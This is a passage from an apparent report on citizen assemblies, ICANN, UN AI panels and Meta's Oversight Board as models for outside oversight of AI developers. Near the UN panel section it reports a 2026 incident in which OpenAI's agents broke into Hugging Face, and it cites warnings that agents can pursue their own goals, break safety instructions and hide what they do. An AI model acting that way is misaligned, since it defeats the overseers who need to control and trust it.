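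OpenAI first linked public input to the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, a year later. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes some of that February's revisions to pilot studies involving about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise that followed in August, in which roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, each looked at between five and 20 requests to a chatbot. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. They did not discuss the requests with each other or read the whole Model Spec.

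OpenAI compared these rankings with its rules by having a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

Some of the 80% agreement could come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Having the same model rank the answers without seeing the rules would have helped to show how much of the agreement came from that training.

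OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a researcher and some by a model, and sent them through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise the outcomes:

| What participants favoured | What OpenAI did | Its reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political writing for a broad audience, whatever the party or politician | Adopted | It made an existing rule clearer |
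| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | The risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fitted OpenAI's intentions but needed more research and safeguards |

The adopted change was small because the Model Spec already allowed general political persuasion that did not exploit anyone's characteristics. OpenAI had said that public input was less likely to change its higher-level rules. But its reason for refusing tailored political content is good, since someone ranking answers to a single request would not naturally think about a campaign sending ten million different messages.

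The survey participants and OpenAI's well-being council gave the company opposite advice on erotica. The council objected to the adult mode out of concern about children and emotional dependence, and OpenAI acknowledges that the survey participants considered neither. An assembly would have heard from both psychologists and adults who wanted the feature. Its members might still have supported erotica, but their support would have been much harder to dismiss.

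According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the document, and staff from a range of departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one source of ideas, alongside internal testing, new products and changes in safety policy.

OpenAI has also published the participants' reasoning. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. The criteria often conflict. For a request about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the answer leave out moral and religious commentary, and another is that it include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. When they used the criteria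 to score new answers, the scores ranked about three quarters of the pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd did. Outsiders can use the dataset to check a model against what participants said they wanted, but OpenAI has not promised to train its models to match it.

### How often governments follow their assemblies

Governments have held far more assemblies than companies have, so their record gives some idea of what to expect. The OECD collected nearly 300 deliberative exercises for its 2020 report *Catching the Deliberative Wave*, but had information about what happened to the recommendations in only 55. In about three quarters of these, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in six they carried out none.

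That adoption rate is probably an overestimate. An authority that ignored its assembly has little reason to keep good records, so adoption may well be lower in the missing cases. The figures also do not show how many of the measures the authorities had already planned.

Ireland had the best-known successes. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, with an independent chair, recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all circumstances. In 2017, 64% of the members voted to allow it for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. Many politicians thought this went further than voters would accept. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and 66% of voters voted to lift the ban.

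Parliament had to deal with each recommendation in public, and the voters, rather than the citizens who made the recommendations, decided both questions. The system has also failed at times. The convention voted by 85% to strengthen economic and social rights in the constitution, but no government has put that to a referendum. In 2024 voters heavily rejected an amendment on care in the family, which the government had reworded from another assembly's proposal.

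President Emmanuel Macron of France made a stronger promise to the climate convention, a group of 150 people chosen by lot that he set up after the yellow vest protests against a fuel tax. He said he would pass their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They gave him 149 proposals in June 2020. He accepted 146 and rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

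Ministers and legislators filtered the proposals later, when they turned them into law. For example, the convention wanted to ban domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most routes. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. When the members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

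Macron could reasonably say that 150 people should not write a country's laws and that elected legislators are supposed to amend bills. His mistake was to promise otherwise. Because he made the promise in public and the convention wrote down exactly what it wanted, anyone could compare the four hours it proposed with the two and a half hours in the law.

That comparison is usually impossible for the company exercises. A deliberative poll produces percentages rather than a list of recommendations, so nobody can calculate Meta's adoption rate. If 70% of participants support an idea "with safeguards", almost any product with user settings could count as following their advice.

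### What the sponsor controls

In each of these company exercises, the sponsor helped choose what people would discuss. Meta picked the subject and the four countries for its chatbot forum. One of its criteria is that a topic should concern a whole area of governance, "not just a single product". This tends to exclude decisions such as whether to launch a particular chatbot for teenagers, though outsiders may most want a say in those. OpenAI chose the requests that its participants saw.

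A company has some reason to set the agenda, since it knows which decisions are still open, and a forum on a settled question wastes everybody's time. It could fairly easily give up part of that control, for example by letting participants in one forum choose the subject of the next.

Critics also complain that the groups are small, but how much size matters depends on a group's purpose. About 390 Americans took part in Meta's 2023 forum, enough to estimate national opinion to within roughly five percentage points if they were a random sample. The margin of error is wider for subgroups, such as participants from one state. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law in which 52 participants came from Colorado, and a random sample of that size has a margin of about 14 points. An assembly can be smaller because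 it mainly produces reasoned proposals, although 40 people cannot represent every language and religion among a chatbot's users.

AI may make larger deliberative forums affordable. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) argues that it could change the "basic economics of collective action", which have always limited how many people can deliberate. Meta's forums already show part of this change, because they use software to manage video calls, which costs much less than hiring hundreds of trained facilitators. But adding participants would not help if the company could still ignore them.

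Participants in a single event cannot easily object to what the company does with their input, because the event ends before the company acts. OpenAI did not ask its participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It could have, since 685 of them returned to rank more answers for the study by Hitzig and colleagues.

Participants also have no right to an answer. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days to every recommendation from its Oversight Board, but it has made no such commitment to the thousands of people in its Community Forums. A written reply to each main finding would take the company very little effort and would at least show whether it had rejected, postponed or forgotten an idea.

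### A permanent council in Ostbelgien

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has tried to fix several of these problems at once. It has about 80,000 people and its own parliament, which voted in 2019 to create a permanent system of citizen deliberation.

A Citizens' Council of 24 people runs the system. Members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months, so the council always has some experienced members. The council chooses the questions, which can come from politicians or from any resident who collects 100 signatures. For each question, it sets up a separate assembly of up to 50 people chosen by lot, who meet over several weekends and write recommendations.

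The parliament then has to discuss the recommendations with the assembly in public. A committee and the responsible minister must say what they intend to do about each one and give reasons for any they reject. The council, which outlasts each assembly, tracks whether the politicians keep their promises, and they must return for another public session on their progress.

Politicians in Ostbelgien must respond to the citizens' recommendations but can still refuse them, so the citizens' power is advisory. Ostbelgien is also unusually small, and a council member may well run into the minister in daily life. That puts pressure on politicians that a panel of chatbot users in 19 countries would not be able to exert on a company.

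Paris has gone further by letting its permanent assembly of 100 residents work with city officials and councillors to draft a bill for the city council to vote on. The council passed the first such bill, on homelessness, in 2024. Claudia Chwalisz, who advises governments on assemblies, draws lessons from this joint drafting in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. Joint drafting should reduce the problem seen in the French convention, where officials rewrote the citizens' work after it was finished, but it also gives officials more chances to steer the citizens early on.

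Ostbelgien draws the members of its council by lot from people who have already served in an assembly. Meta could already form a council the same way, because more than 9,000 people have taken part in its forums. It would be harder for Meta to let those people choose the next forum's question, including one about a product it had not yet launched.

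## International bodies: ICANN and the United Nations AI panels

People in nearly every country use the largest AI models, so a representative oversight body would need members from much of the world. The closest precedent inside a private organisation is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that has coordinated the internet's addresses since 1998. It decides, for example, which domain endings, such as .com, can exist and who runs them. Sharing power is easier for ICANN because it has no shareholders who could lose dividends when its directors put the public first. The United Nations has more recently created two bodies on AI, but neither has a role inside any company.

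### Sixteen directors from five regions

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) divide the voting seats on its board like this:

| Who fills the seats | Seats |
| --- | --- |
| A nominating committee drawn from ICANN's various groups | 8 |
| Organisations that distribute numerical internet addresses | 2 |
| Managers of national domains, such as .uk | 2 |
| Businesses and non-commercial groups concerned with general domains, such as .com | 2 |
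| Individual internet users | 1 |
| ICANN's president | 1 |

Each of five world regions must have at least one director on ICANN's board and no more than five, not counting the president. These limits stop Americans from filling the board, but they are loose. A single Australian could satisfy the minimum for the region that also contains China and India, and a candidate with dual citizenship can choose which country to count under.

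ICANN's directors, like worker directors in Germany, must act in the organization's interests, not as representatives of whoever nominated them. A director from Kenya brings knowledge of the country but has no duty to argue for its interests. Government officials cannot be directors.

### The worldwide election of 2000

Individual users were originally going to choose nine of the 19 directors on ICANN's board. In 2000, ICANN held a worldwide online vote for five of those seats, one for each region. An observer from the Carter Center, the human rights organisation founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, wrote its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*.

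Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register for free. ICANN then mailed each person a code to enter online before voting. It expected about 20,000 people to register, but 158,000 did. A late surge overwhelmed its server, so an unknown number of people gave up. Many of the letters never arrived, particularly in China, perhaps partly because ICANN wrote every address in the Latin alphabet. Of those who registered, 76,183 activated their membership and 34,035, about one in five, voted.

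The membership figures below come from ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000), and HPCwire (2000) listed the winners outside North America:

| Region | Active members | Votes | Turnout | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia and Pacific | 38,246 | 17,745 | 46% | Masanobu Katoh, Japan |
| Europe | 23,442 | 11,309 | 48% | Andy Müller-Maguhn, Germany |
| North America | 10,632 | 3,449 | 32% | Karl Auerbach, United States |
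| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,548 | 1,402 | 40% | Ivan Moura Campos, Brazil |
| Africa | 315 | 130 | 41% | Nii Quaynor, Ghana |

A vote in Africa counted about 136 times as much as one in Asia. The committee that designed the election accepted this because it expected a later, global vote for the other four seats to restore some balance, but that vote never took place.

The small numbers also made the election easy to capture. One large employer could have decided the African seat. In Japan, a corporation and some government agencies apparently asked people to register and vote for a Japanese candidate. The Carter Center's observer considered the election valid but thought it virtually impossible to judge the integrity of the voter list. The observer added that some people would argue the real safeguard was that too little was at stake for anyone to steal the election. An election for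 directors of a leading AI developer would lack that safeguard because more would be at stake.

North Americans elected Auerbach, a Cisco engineer, as a director of ICANN. ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) called him "a fierce critic" of the organization. He asked to see ICANN's financial records and successfully sued when he did not get them, according to InternetNews' *Some Say ICANN Loses Legitimacy*. He could do this because directors have a legal right to information that advisory council members lack.

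ICANN did not repeat the public election. In February 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, argued that it was a mistake to let a self-selected pool of unknown voters choose directors, and by the end of the year ICANN had adopted bylaws without publicly elected seats. Michael Froomkin, a law professor, told InternetNews that the staff could not stand criticism and was making sure it "never has to face the user community in an election again".

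Both explanations are plausible. Lynn was right that nobody could verify the voters, but the Carter Center had suggested practical fixes, such as a bigger server, more languages and an outside contractor to keep the voter list. ICANN gave up on elections soon after one had produced an awkward director. Users now nominate their one director through a 15-member committee. Regional user organisations choose ten of its members, and ICANN's nominating committee chooses the other five.

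### Governments as advisers

Governments take part in ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee, which any national government can join. The committee sends a non-voting liaison to board meetings. Its advice carries the most weight when the members reach consensus, meaning that none formally objects. The board can reject consensus advice only if at least 60% of directors (ten of the 16) agree.

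Rejecting the governments' advice takes ten votes, only one more than the majority of all directors already required for policy decisions that substantially affect outsiders. The larger burden is that the board must then try in good faith to find a solution both sides accept, and publish its reasons if it cannot. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* argues that this burden can sway directors before they vote. The board can still refuse, as it did in 2011 when it approved the .xxx domain for pornography.

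The consensus rule also lets any single government block the stronger kind of advice. If 100 governments want ICANN to stop something and one formally objects, the 60% rule does not apply.

### The .amazon dispute

In April 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run the internet domain .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. Brazil and Peru warned that private ownership would stop people from using the domain to protect the Amazon region or to bring together websites about its inhabitants. ICANN's evaluators nevertheless gave the application all 41 possible points and found that "Amazon" was not on the lists of protected geographic names.

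In July 2013 the governments' committee advised by consensus that Amazon's applications should not proceed. Consensus was possible because the United States, Amazon's home country, stayed neutral after earlier resisting. An independent expert, apparently unaware of this advice, then rejected a separate objection made on behalf of the region. He found no evidence that the company's use of its name there over nearly two decades had hurt anyone, and noted that .amazonia would probably still be available. In May 2014 a committee of ICANN's board followed the governments' advice and rejected the applications.

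Amazon took the case to independent review. A three-member panel ruled, with one member partly dissenting, that the board had wrongly given the governments "complete deference" (International Centre for Dispute Resolution, *Final Declaration*, 2017). The governments did not have to explain their advice, but the board needed a sound public policy reason for acting on it, and the panel found none in the record. The governments' committee had also denied Amazon a chance to submit a written statement.

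In the negotiations that followed, the eight countries of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization wanted something close to a veto over how Amazon used .amazon, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. Amazon offered lists of protected names and a minority position in any body that set policy for the domain. In May 2019, ICANN's board found "no public policy reason" to stop the applications. Domain Incite also reported that Amazon promised one .amazon address each to the eight countries and the treaty organisation. Amazon got the domain in 2020.

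The governments delayed Amazon for years but gained little. The review was fair to the company, which had followed the published rules, but Amazon could also afford years of legal work. The people who live along the Amazon River had to rely on their governments to speak for them, and those governments never had to write down a reason that would survive review. If an AI developer gave governments a similar advisory role, it would make sense to require reasons with the advice and to hear the other side first.

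### Removing the board

Since 2016, when the US government gave up its remaining supervision of ICANN, five groups have had the power to remove its directors. The groups are the governments' committee, the users' committee and the three organisations that nominate two directors each. Together the groups form the Empowered Community, a legal association that can also reject budgets and sue ICANN to enforce its rights.

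| To remove | The groups need |
| --- | --- |
| A director from the nominating committee | Three groups in favour and no more than one against |
| A director whom one of the groups nominated | A three-quarters majority inside that group |
| The whole board except the president | Four groups in favour and no more than one against |

The groups that can remove ICANN's directors don't have to prove misconduct. Before taking a seat, every director except the president signs a letter of resignation that takes effect automatically if the groups vote for removal, so a removed director has little to argue about in court. Recalling the whole board normally takes up to ten weeks, which is fairly quick for replacing people who approved the release of an AI model but far too slow to stop the release itself.

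For nearly nine years no group tried to use the Empowered Community's powers against ICANN. *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy, 2025) describes the first attempt. The board had indefinitely postponed a review of its own accountability and transparency, which the bylaws require every five years. The users' committee asked the other four groups to help challenge the delay. It needed support from two of them but got none. The managers of national domains objected because they thought constant reviews were wearing volunteers out and ICANN should first rethink the whole system.

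In 2026, the users' committee tried to block a bylaw change about the reviews. The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that the committee again won no support from any other group.

The other groups may well have been right about the reviews, but users cannot enforce anything at ICANN unless governments or the organisations that run the domain system agree with them. Three public directors on a board of 15 would have the same problem. The power to recall the board may make directors more careful even if no one uses it, but this is hard to check.

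### From an advisory body to a scientific panel

ICANN's groups have real power over one organisation. The UN's AI bodies have a much wider subject and no power over any company.

Secretary-General António Guterres created the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to suggest how countries should govern the technology together. Its 39 members served in a personal capacity, but several worked for companies that develop AI. One of the two co-chairs, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google, and another member, Mira Murati, was then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, the body found that 118 countries had no part in any of seven prominent international AI governance efforts. It recommended, among other things, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

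Governments adopted both ideas. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms the following February, Minkara writes for the UN's information centre in Washington. The 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants to an open call, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*. Guterres proposed the list and the Assembly voted on it. New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts* reports that the United States insisted on a recorded vote.

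The panel's members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The resolution allows no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two each from Germany and the United States and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, which is a weaker protection than Meta's rule barring its employees from the Oversight Board. The United Nations' *Panel Members* includes the private sector among members' backgrounds. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

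Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence. The selection process is meant to meet both needs. The open call and personal appointments favour independence, while the regional balance and the Assembly's vote give governments a reason to accept the results.

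### The panel's first year

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel can explain what the evidence shows about a danger, but it does not tell governments which law to pass.

The panel released that report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It was meant to give the governments and others discussing AI policy there a common set of facts. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety, and includes a warning that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

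In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, although the panel's report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The omission matters because a government that reads about what "AI systems" do may not ask which executive approved them.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the next publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announced a brief on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel saw the immediate lesson as being that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It also pointed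 to practices in aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

The brief appeared on 21 September, about two months after the break-in and a month after METR published its own investigation. That is fast for a UN body, but too late to affect how OpenAI handled the incident at the time.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries agreed to support after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to each full report.

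Governments are more directly involved in this report than in the UN panel's work. Each participating government nominates someone to an expert advisory panel, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The advisers comment on drafts, but the independent writers have full discretion over the content. The UN panel's 40 members are responsible for its report, and none of them represents a government.

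The Safety Report's narrower subject is an advantage for anyone overseeing a developer. It focuses on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work, while the UN panel also has to cover agriculture, culture and education. But the UN panel has a better claim to speak to the whole world, because every member state could vote on its members.

### Effects on developers

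No developer appears to have publicly credited any of these three AI bodies with changing a model release, a safety policy or its behaviour rules. The closest case is the interim Safety Report, published in May 2024 just before the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks. But the governments running the summit had asked for those promises, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023.

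The bodies may have influenced developers in ways that are hard to see. For example, a safety researcher might use the Safety Report to win an argument with a manager without anyone outside the company knowing. Even a change at OpenAI that matched the UN panel's brief would be weak evidence of the panel's influence, because the Hugging Face incident gave the company strong reasons of its own to isolate its test systems better.

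The clearest influence so far is on governments, which created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue within about a year of the advisory body's recommendations. Governments could use the panel's findings to write laws that bind developers, but that route is slow, and the panel's members began their terms only in February 2026.

### What an overseer could borrow

A company-level body could use these reports, which the company did not write, as evidence. If executives tell a review board that hidden misbehaviour by agents is only a theoretical worry, the board could point to the panel's September brief. Organisers of a citizens' assembly could include the Safety Report in the briefing papers so that the sponsor has less control over what participants learn.

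The UN could also help find members. A developer in San Francisco probably knows few suitable people in Senegal or Pakistan, while the UN has just received 2,600 applications from around the world. The developer could ask the UN for a shortlist and adopt ICANN's limits of at least one and at most five members per region on a board of 15. This would limit North Americans to a third of the seats, though it would not settle which public the members should represent.

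Access to developers' information would be harder to arrange. The UN panel analyses existing research and has no right to a developer's unpublished test results. A company could give foreign members of its own oversight body more access, but American export controls might prevent it from showing some of them technical details of its models. Members who made the body more representative could then have less information than the others.

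Annual reports also come too rarely for an oversight body, which usually has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release this month. A developer may release several important models between reports. The panel can publish briefs more often, but it has to learn of a danger first, and in July it learned of one only after the agents had broken out.

Neither the UN panel nor the Safety Report can require a developer to do anything. ICANN's five groups can remove its directors because the bylaws give them that right and the directors have signed their resignations in advance. OpenAI has made no comparable promise to the UN panel and did not have to reply to the September brief.

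## Measuring whether an outside body changes decisions

The best data on whether a company acts on an outside body's advice come from Meta's Oversight Board, which has made more than 300 recommendations since 2021. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of its members, say in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them "either whole or in part". The Board's own records support a much lower figure, and even a 100% adoption rate would not show that the Board had changed what Meta did.

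### What counts as adopted

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) sorts its recommendations by what had happened to them by August 2025:

| Status | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Carried out, with published evidence | 60 |
| Partly carried out, with published evidence | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published evidence | 47 |
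| Declined after Meta studied whether it was feasible | 12 |
| Declined | 34 |
| Ignored or turned into something else | 26 |

The report's headline figure, 74% of 317 recommendations, covers the first four rows. Those rows add up to 77%, so the Board must have counted slightly differently. Published evidence shows full or partial adoption of only 107 recommendations, or 34%.

The 89 recommendations in progress are hard to classify. Some will turn into real changes. Meta aligned its rules for Facebook and Instagram about four years after the Board first asked it to in January 2021. But a company can also report progress indefinitely without ever making the change.

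People often drop these distinctions when they repeat the figure. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, states that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations, which is wrong according to the Board's own table. An earlier Board page, *Growing Our Impact Through Policy*, gave about 65% because it excluded work that Meta said it was already doing. By that definition, the August 2025 figure would be 62%.

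The trend is more encouraging. In early 2023 the Board had evidence that 44 of its 214 recommendations (21%) had been fully or partly adopted.

Meta keeps a separate count of its commitments. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Meta (2023) reported a figure of 78% at the end of 2022. In this count, a promise to look into an idea counts as much as a finished change. The Board counts what Meta has done since, and it requires proof before it puts a recommendation in either of the top two rows.

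The Board and Meta also disagree about when a recommendation is finished. The Board asked Meta to ensure that its new research tool was as good as CrowdTangle, an older tool that Meta had shut down. The Board would consider this done when at least 75% of surveyed researchers said they could carry on their work. In its appendix for late 2025, Meta describes some improvements to the tool but mentions no survey. It lists the recommendation as implemented in part and marks its status as "Complete", which seems to mean that Meta has stopped working on the request.

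### Why adoption is not influence

A body's influence on a decision is the difference its advice makes to the chance of a change:

$$\text{influence} = P(\text{change} \mid \text{advice}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{no advice}).$$

Suppose a company has an 80% chance of adding a safety warning without any advice, and an outside body's advice raises that to 90%. The advice will probably be recorded as adopted, but its influence is only 10 percentage points. Now suppose the company has a 5% chance of delaying a profitable product, and advice raises that to 40%. This advice will probably be recorded as rejected, although its influence is 35 points. A body that wants a good adoption rate therefore has reason to ask for the warning, even though asking for the delay would do more to change the company's decisions.

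Meta would have made some of the Board's recommended changes anyway. In 2021 the Board asked Facebook to publish how many accounts it restricts, broken down by region and country. Meta marked the recommendation complete in late 2025, citing reports it publishes under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those reports cover only EU countries, and the law requires them regardless of what the Board recommends.

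Requests that are easy to carry out also raise the adoption rate. Shiffman, Miller and colleagues tracked Meta's responses for the Oversight Board. In *Burden of Proof* (2024), they found that 51% of the recommendations with evidence of adoption asked for changes to the wording of Meta's rules, and 29% asked for changes to how Meta enforces them. Enforcement made up 47% of the recommendations still in progress. Meta can rewrite a public rule with fairly little work, but a change to its moderation systems needs engineers and has to fit into several teams' plans.

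Meta can also replace a hard request with an easier one. After it wrongly removed a post of Indigenous art as hate speech, the Board asked it to test how accurately its moderators handle art and posts about human rights abuses. Thirteen months later, Meta gave a figure for the accuracy of its hate speech enforcement overall, which it called "consistently very high". Shiffman and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't measure accuracy on the kinds of posts the Board was worried about. To measure that, Meta would have had to label a special sample of posts by hand, and it had other priorities.

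A body may also start asking only for what it expects to get. In another essay, Douek blames the Board's avoidance of hard questions on its desire for influence, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board’s First Term*. If she is right, the Board never made some of the most important recommendations, so Meta never had to accept or refuse them.

The largest gap in the adoption rate is that it leaves out decisions the company never refers to the oversight body. InnovationAus reported that Meta's Oversight Board made 17 recommendations related to Meta's January 2025 overhaul of its content rules, but only after Meta had announced the overhaul. If Meta adopted all 17, the adoption rate would rise, even though the Board had no say in the original decision.

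An adoption rate can also miss real influence. In the first three months of 2023, the Board shortlisted 27 cases, and Meta decided it had been wrong in 17 of them before the Board had ruled on any, according to the Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 transparency report*. Meta restored eight posts and removed nine. The users had already exhausted Meta's appeals, so almost all of these mistakes would probably have stood without the Board. This is unusually clear evidence of influence, though only over 17 posts.

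### A hypothetical calculation

A hypothetical example shows how much these problems could matter. It starts with 300 recommendations and an adoption rate of 75%. All other figures are assumptions chosen to be easy to follow, not estimates for Meta.

| Step | Assumption | What is left | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline figure | The company adopts 225 of 300 | 225 | 75% |
| Remove changes already planned | 60 of the 225 | 165 | 55% |
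| Discount partial adoption | 90 of the 165 are partial and count as half | 120 | 40% |
| Weight by cost | Cheap changes get 1 point, moderate ones 3, expensive ones 10 | 201 of 750 points | 27% |
| Allow for other pressure | A third of what is left would have happened anyway | 134 of 750 points | 18% |

To apply the cost weights, suppose that 180 of the original recommendations are cheap, 90 are moderate and 30 are expensive. At 1, 3 and 10 points each, they are worth 180, 270 and 300 points, or 750 in all. After the discount for partial adoption, the company has adopted the equivalent of 90 cheap, 27 moderate and 3 expensive recommendations, worth 90, 81 and 30 points, or 201 in all.

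The last step covers changes that the company had not planned but would have made later because of a lawsuit, a new law or bad press. A body with a headline rate of 75% might therefore have caused less than a fifth of the changes it asked for, measured by cost.

The result depends heavily on the expensive recommendations. If the company had adopted 12 of them instead of 3, and 9 fewer cheap ones, the cost-weighted rate would be 38% instead of 27%. If it had adopted 40% of each kind, weighting by cost would not change the rate.

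The third figure also depends on the choice of denominator. The table includes the 60 planned changes in the 300 because it measures how much of the advice led to something new. Someone who thinks it unfair to penalise a body for recommending things the company was secretly planning could exclude them, which would raise the figure from 40% to 50%.

Cost is also a poor guide to value, since changing one sentence of a rule may cost almost nothing and affect millions of posts. The cost weights are useful mainly because a company needs little persuading to make cheap changes.

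### What the impact studies compare

Impact studies look at what happened to users after a change. Meta lists 12 of them, based mostly on its internal data.

#### Telling users why a post disappeared

In 2021, the Board recommended that Meta tell users when it removes their posts because of a government request. According to Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025), Meta notified users of 81% of eligible removals on Facebook in the first quarter of 2024 and 90% in the same quarter of 2025. On Instagram, the share rose from 79% to 95%.

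These figures cover all removals under Meta's own rules and do not separate government requests from user reports. Meta also restricts posts in particular countries when governments say they break local law. It notified nearly 100% of the users affected in early 2025, but it gives no earlier figure, so we can't tell whether that rate had improved. The study therefore has no before-and-after comparison for what the Board was asking about.

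The Board may not have caused the general rise either. Meta partly credits regulatory requirements. The mix of removals probably changed too, since Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025 and eligible removals on Facebook fell from over 1.1 billion to about 790 million. If Meta had always been worse at notifying people about the kinds of posts it stopped removing, the rate would have risen even if the notices had not improved.

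A better test would compare Meta with YouTube or TikTok, which face the same European law but have no equivalent of the Board.

#### Iranian protest posts

The second study has a cleverer design. During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta was removing posts that used the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" against the country's supreme leader. The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters also use it to mean "down with Khamenei". The Board took up a case that year and ruled in January 2023 that the slogan was political speech. Meta agreed to allow it during the protests and to reverse earlier penalties.

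Meta did not publish how many posts it restored, so the Board's staff looked for restored posts themselves. Before the ruling, a consultancy had collected public posts from 17 July to 17 October 2022 that contained the slogan. After Meta changed its guidance, the staff repeated the search for the same dates. Any post that appeared only in the second search had presumably been restored. Because both searches covered the same dates, growth in the protest movement could not explain an increase in posts.

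They found 18 such posts on Instagram and reported a statistically significant increase of 28.75%. On Facebook, they found no significant change.

The size of the Instagram increase is doubtful. The first search found 94 posts and the second 102, a rise of about 9%. The staff then dropped 10 posts from accounts that had vanished by the second search, because they could not tell why the accounts had gone. That leaves 84 posts in the first search and a rise of 21%. It is unclear how they got from there to 28.75%. Dropping posts that disappeared while counting posts that appeared also pushes the result upwards.

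The 18 posts could also be explained by users making private accounts public again, or by the search tool covering more accounts the second time. The staff wrote that they could not confidently attribute the whole increase to restored posts. The Oversight Board was more confident in the public announcement, calling the increase "highly likely to be caused by" Meta's change. The five-year report states without qualification that the change "led to a 29% increase". Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025) repeats the figure, rounded to 30%, but notes that there was no clear effect on Facebook.

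The study is still decent evidence that Meta restored some posts, but weak evidence that the ruling made much difference to Iranian protesters, most of whose posts had been written months earlier.

#### Other results

| Change | Comparison | Result | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowing more uses of "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr" | March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025 | 19.5% more daily posts using the word, among posts with over 50,000 views | Events in the news, such as Israel's killing of the leader of Hamas in October 2024 |
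| Answering faster when trusted outside groups report dangerous posts | Spring 2022 with spring 2024 | 81% of reports resolved within five days, up from 69% | Staff or software that Meta was going to add anyway |
| Clearing delays in cross-check, the extra review for prominent accounts | Late 2022 with early 2023 | 96% less time to resolve 90% of tasks | Pressure from the leak that exposed the programme |
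| Protecting posts about breast cancer from automatic removal | None | 2,500 posts in 30 days sent to a human reviewer instead | Not applicable, as there is no earlier figure |

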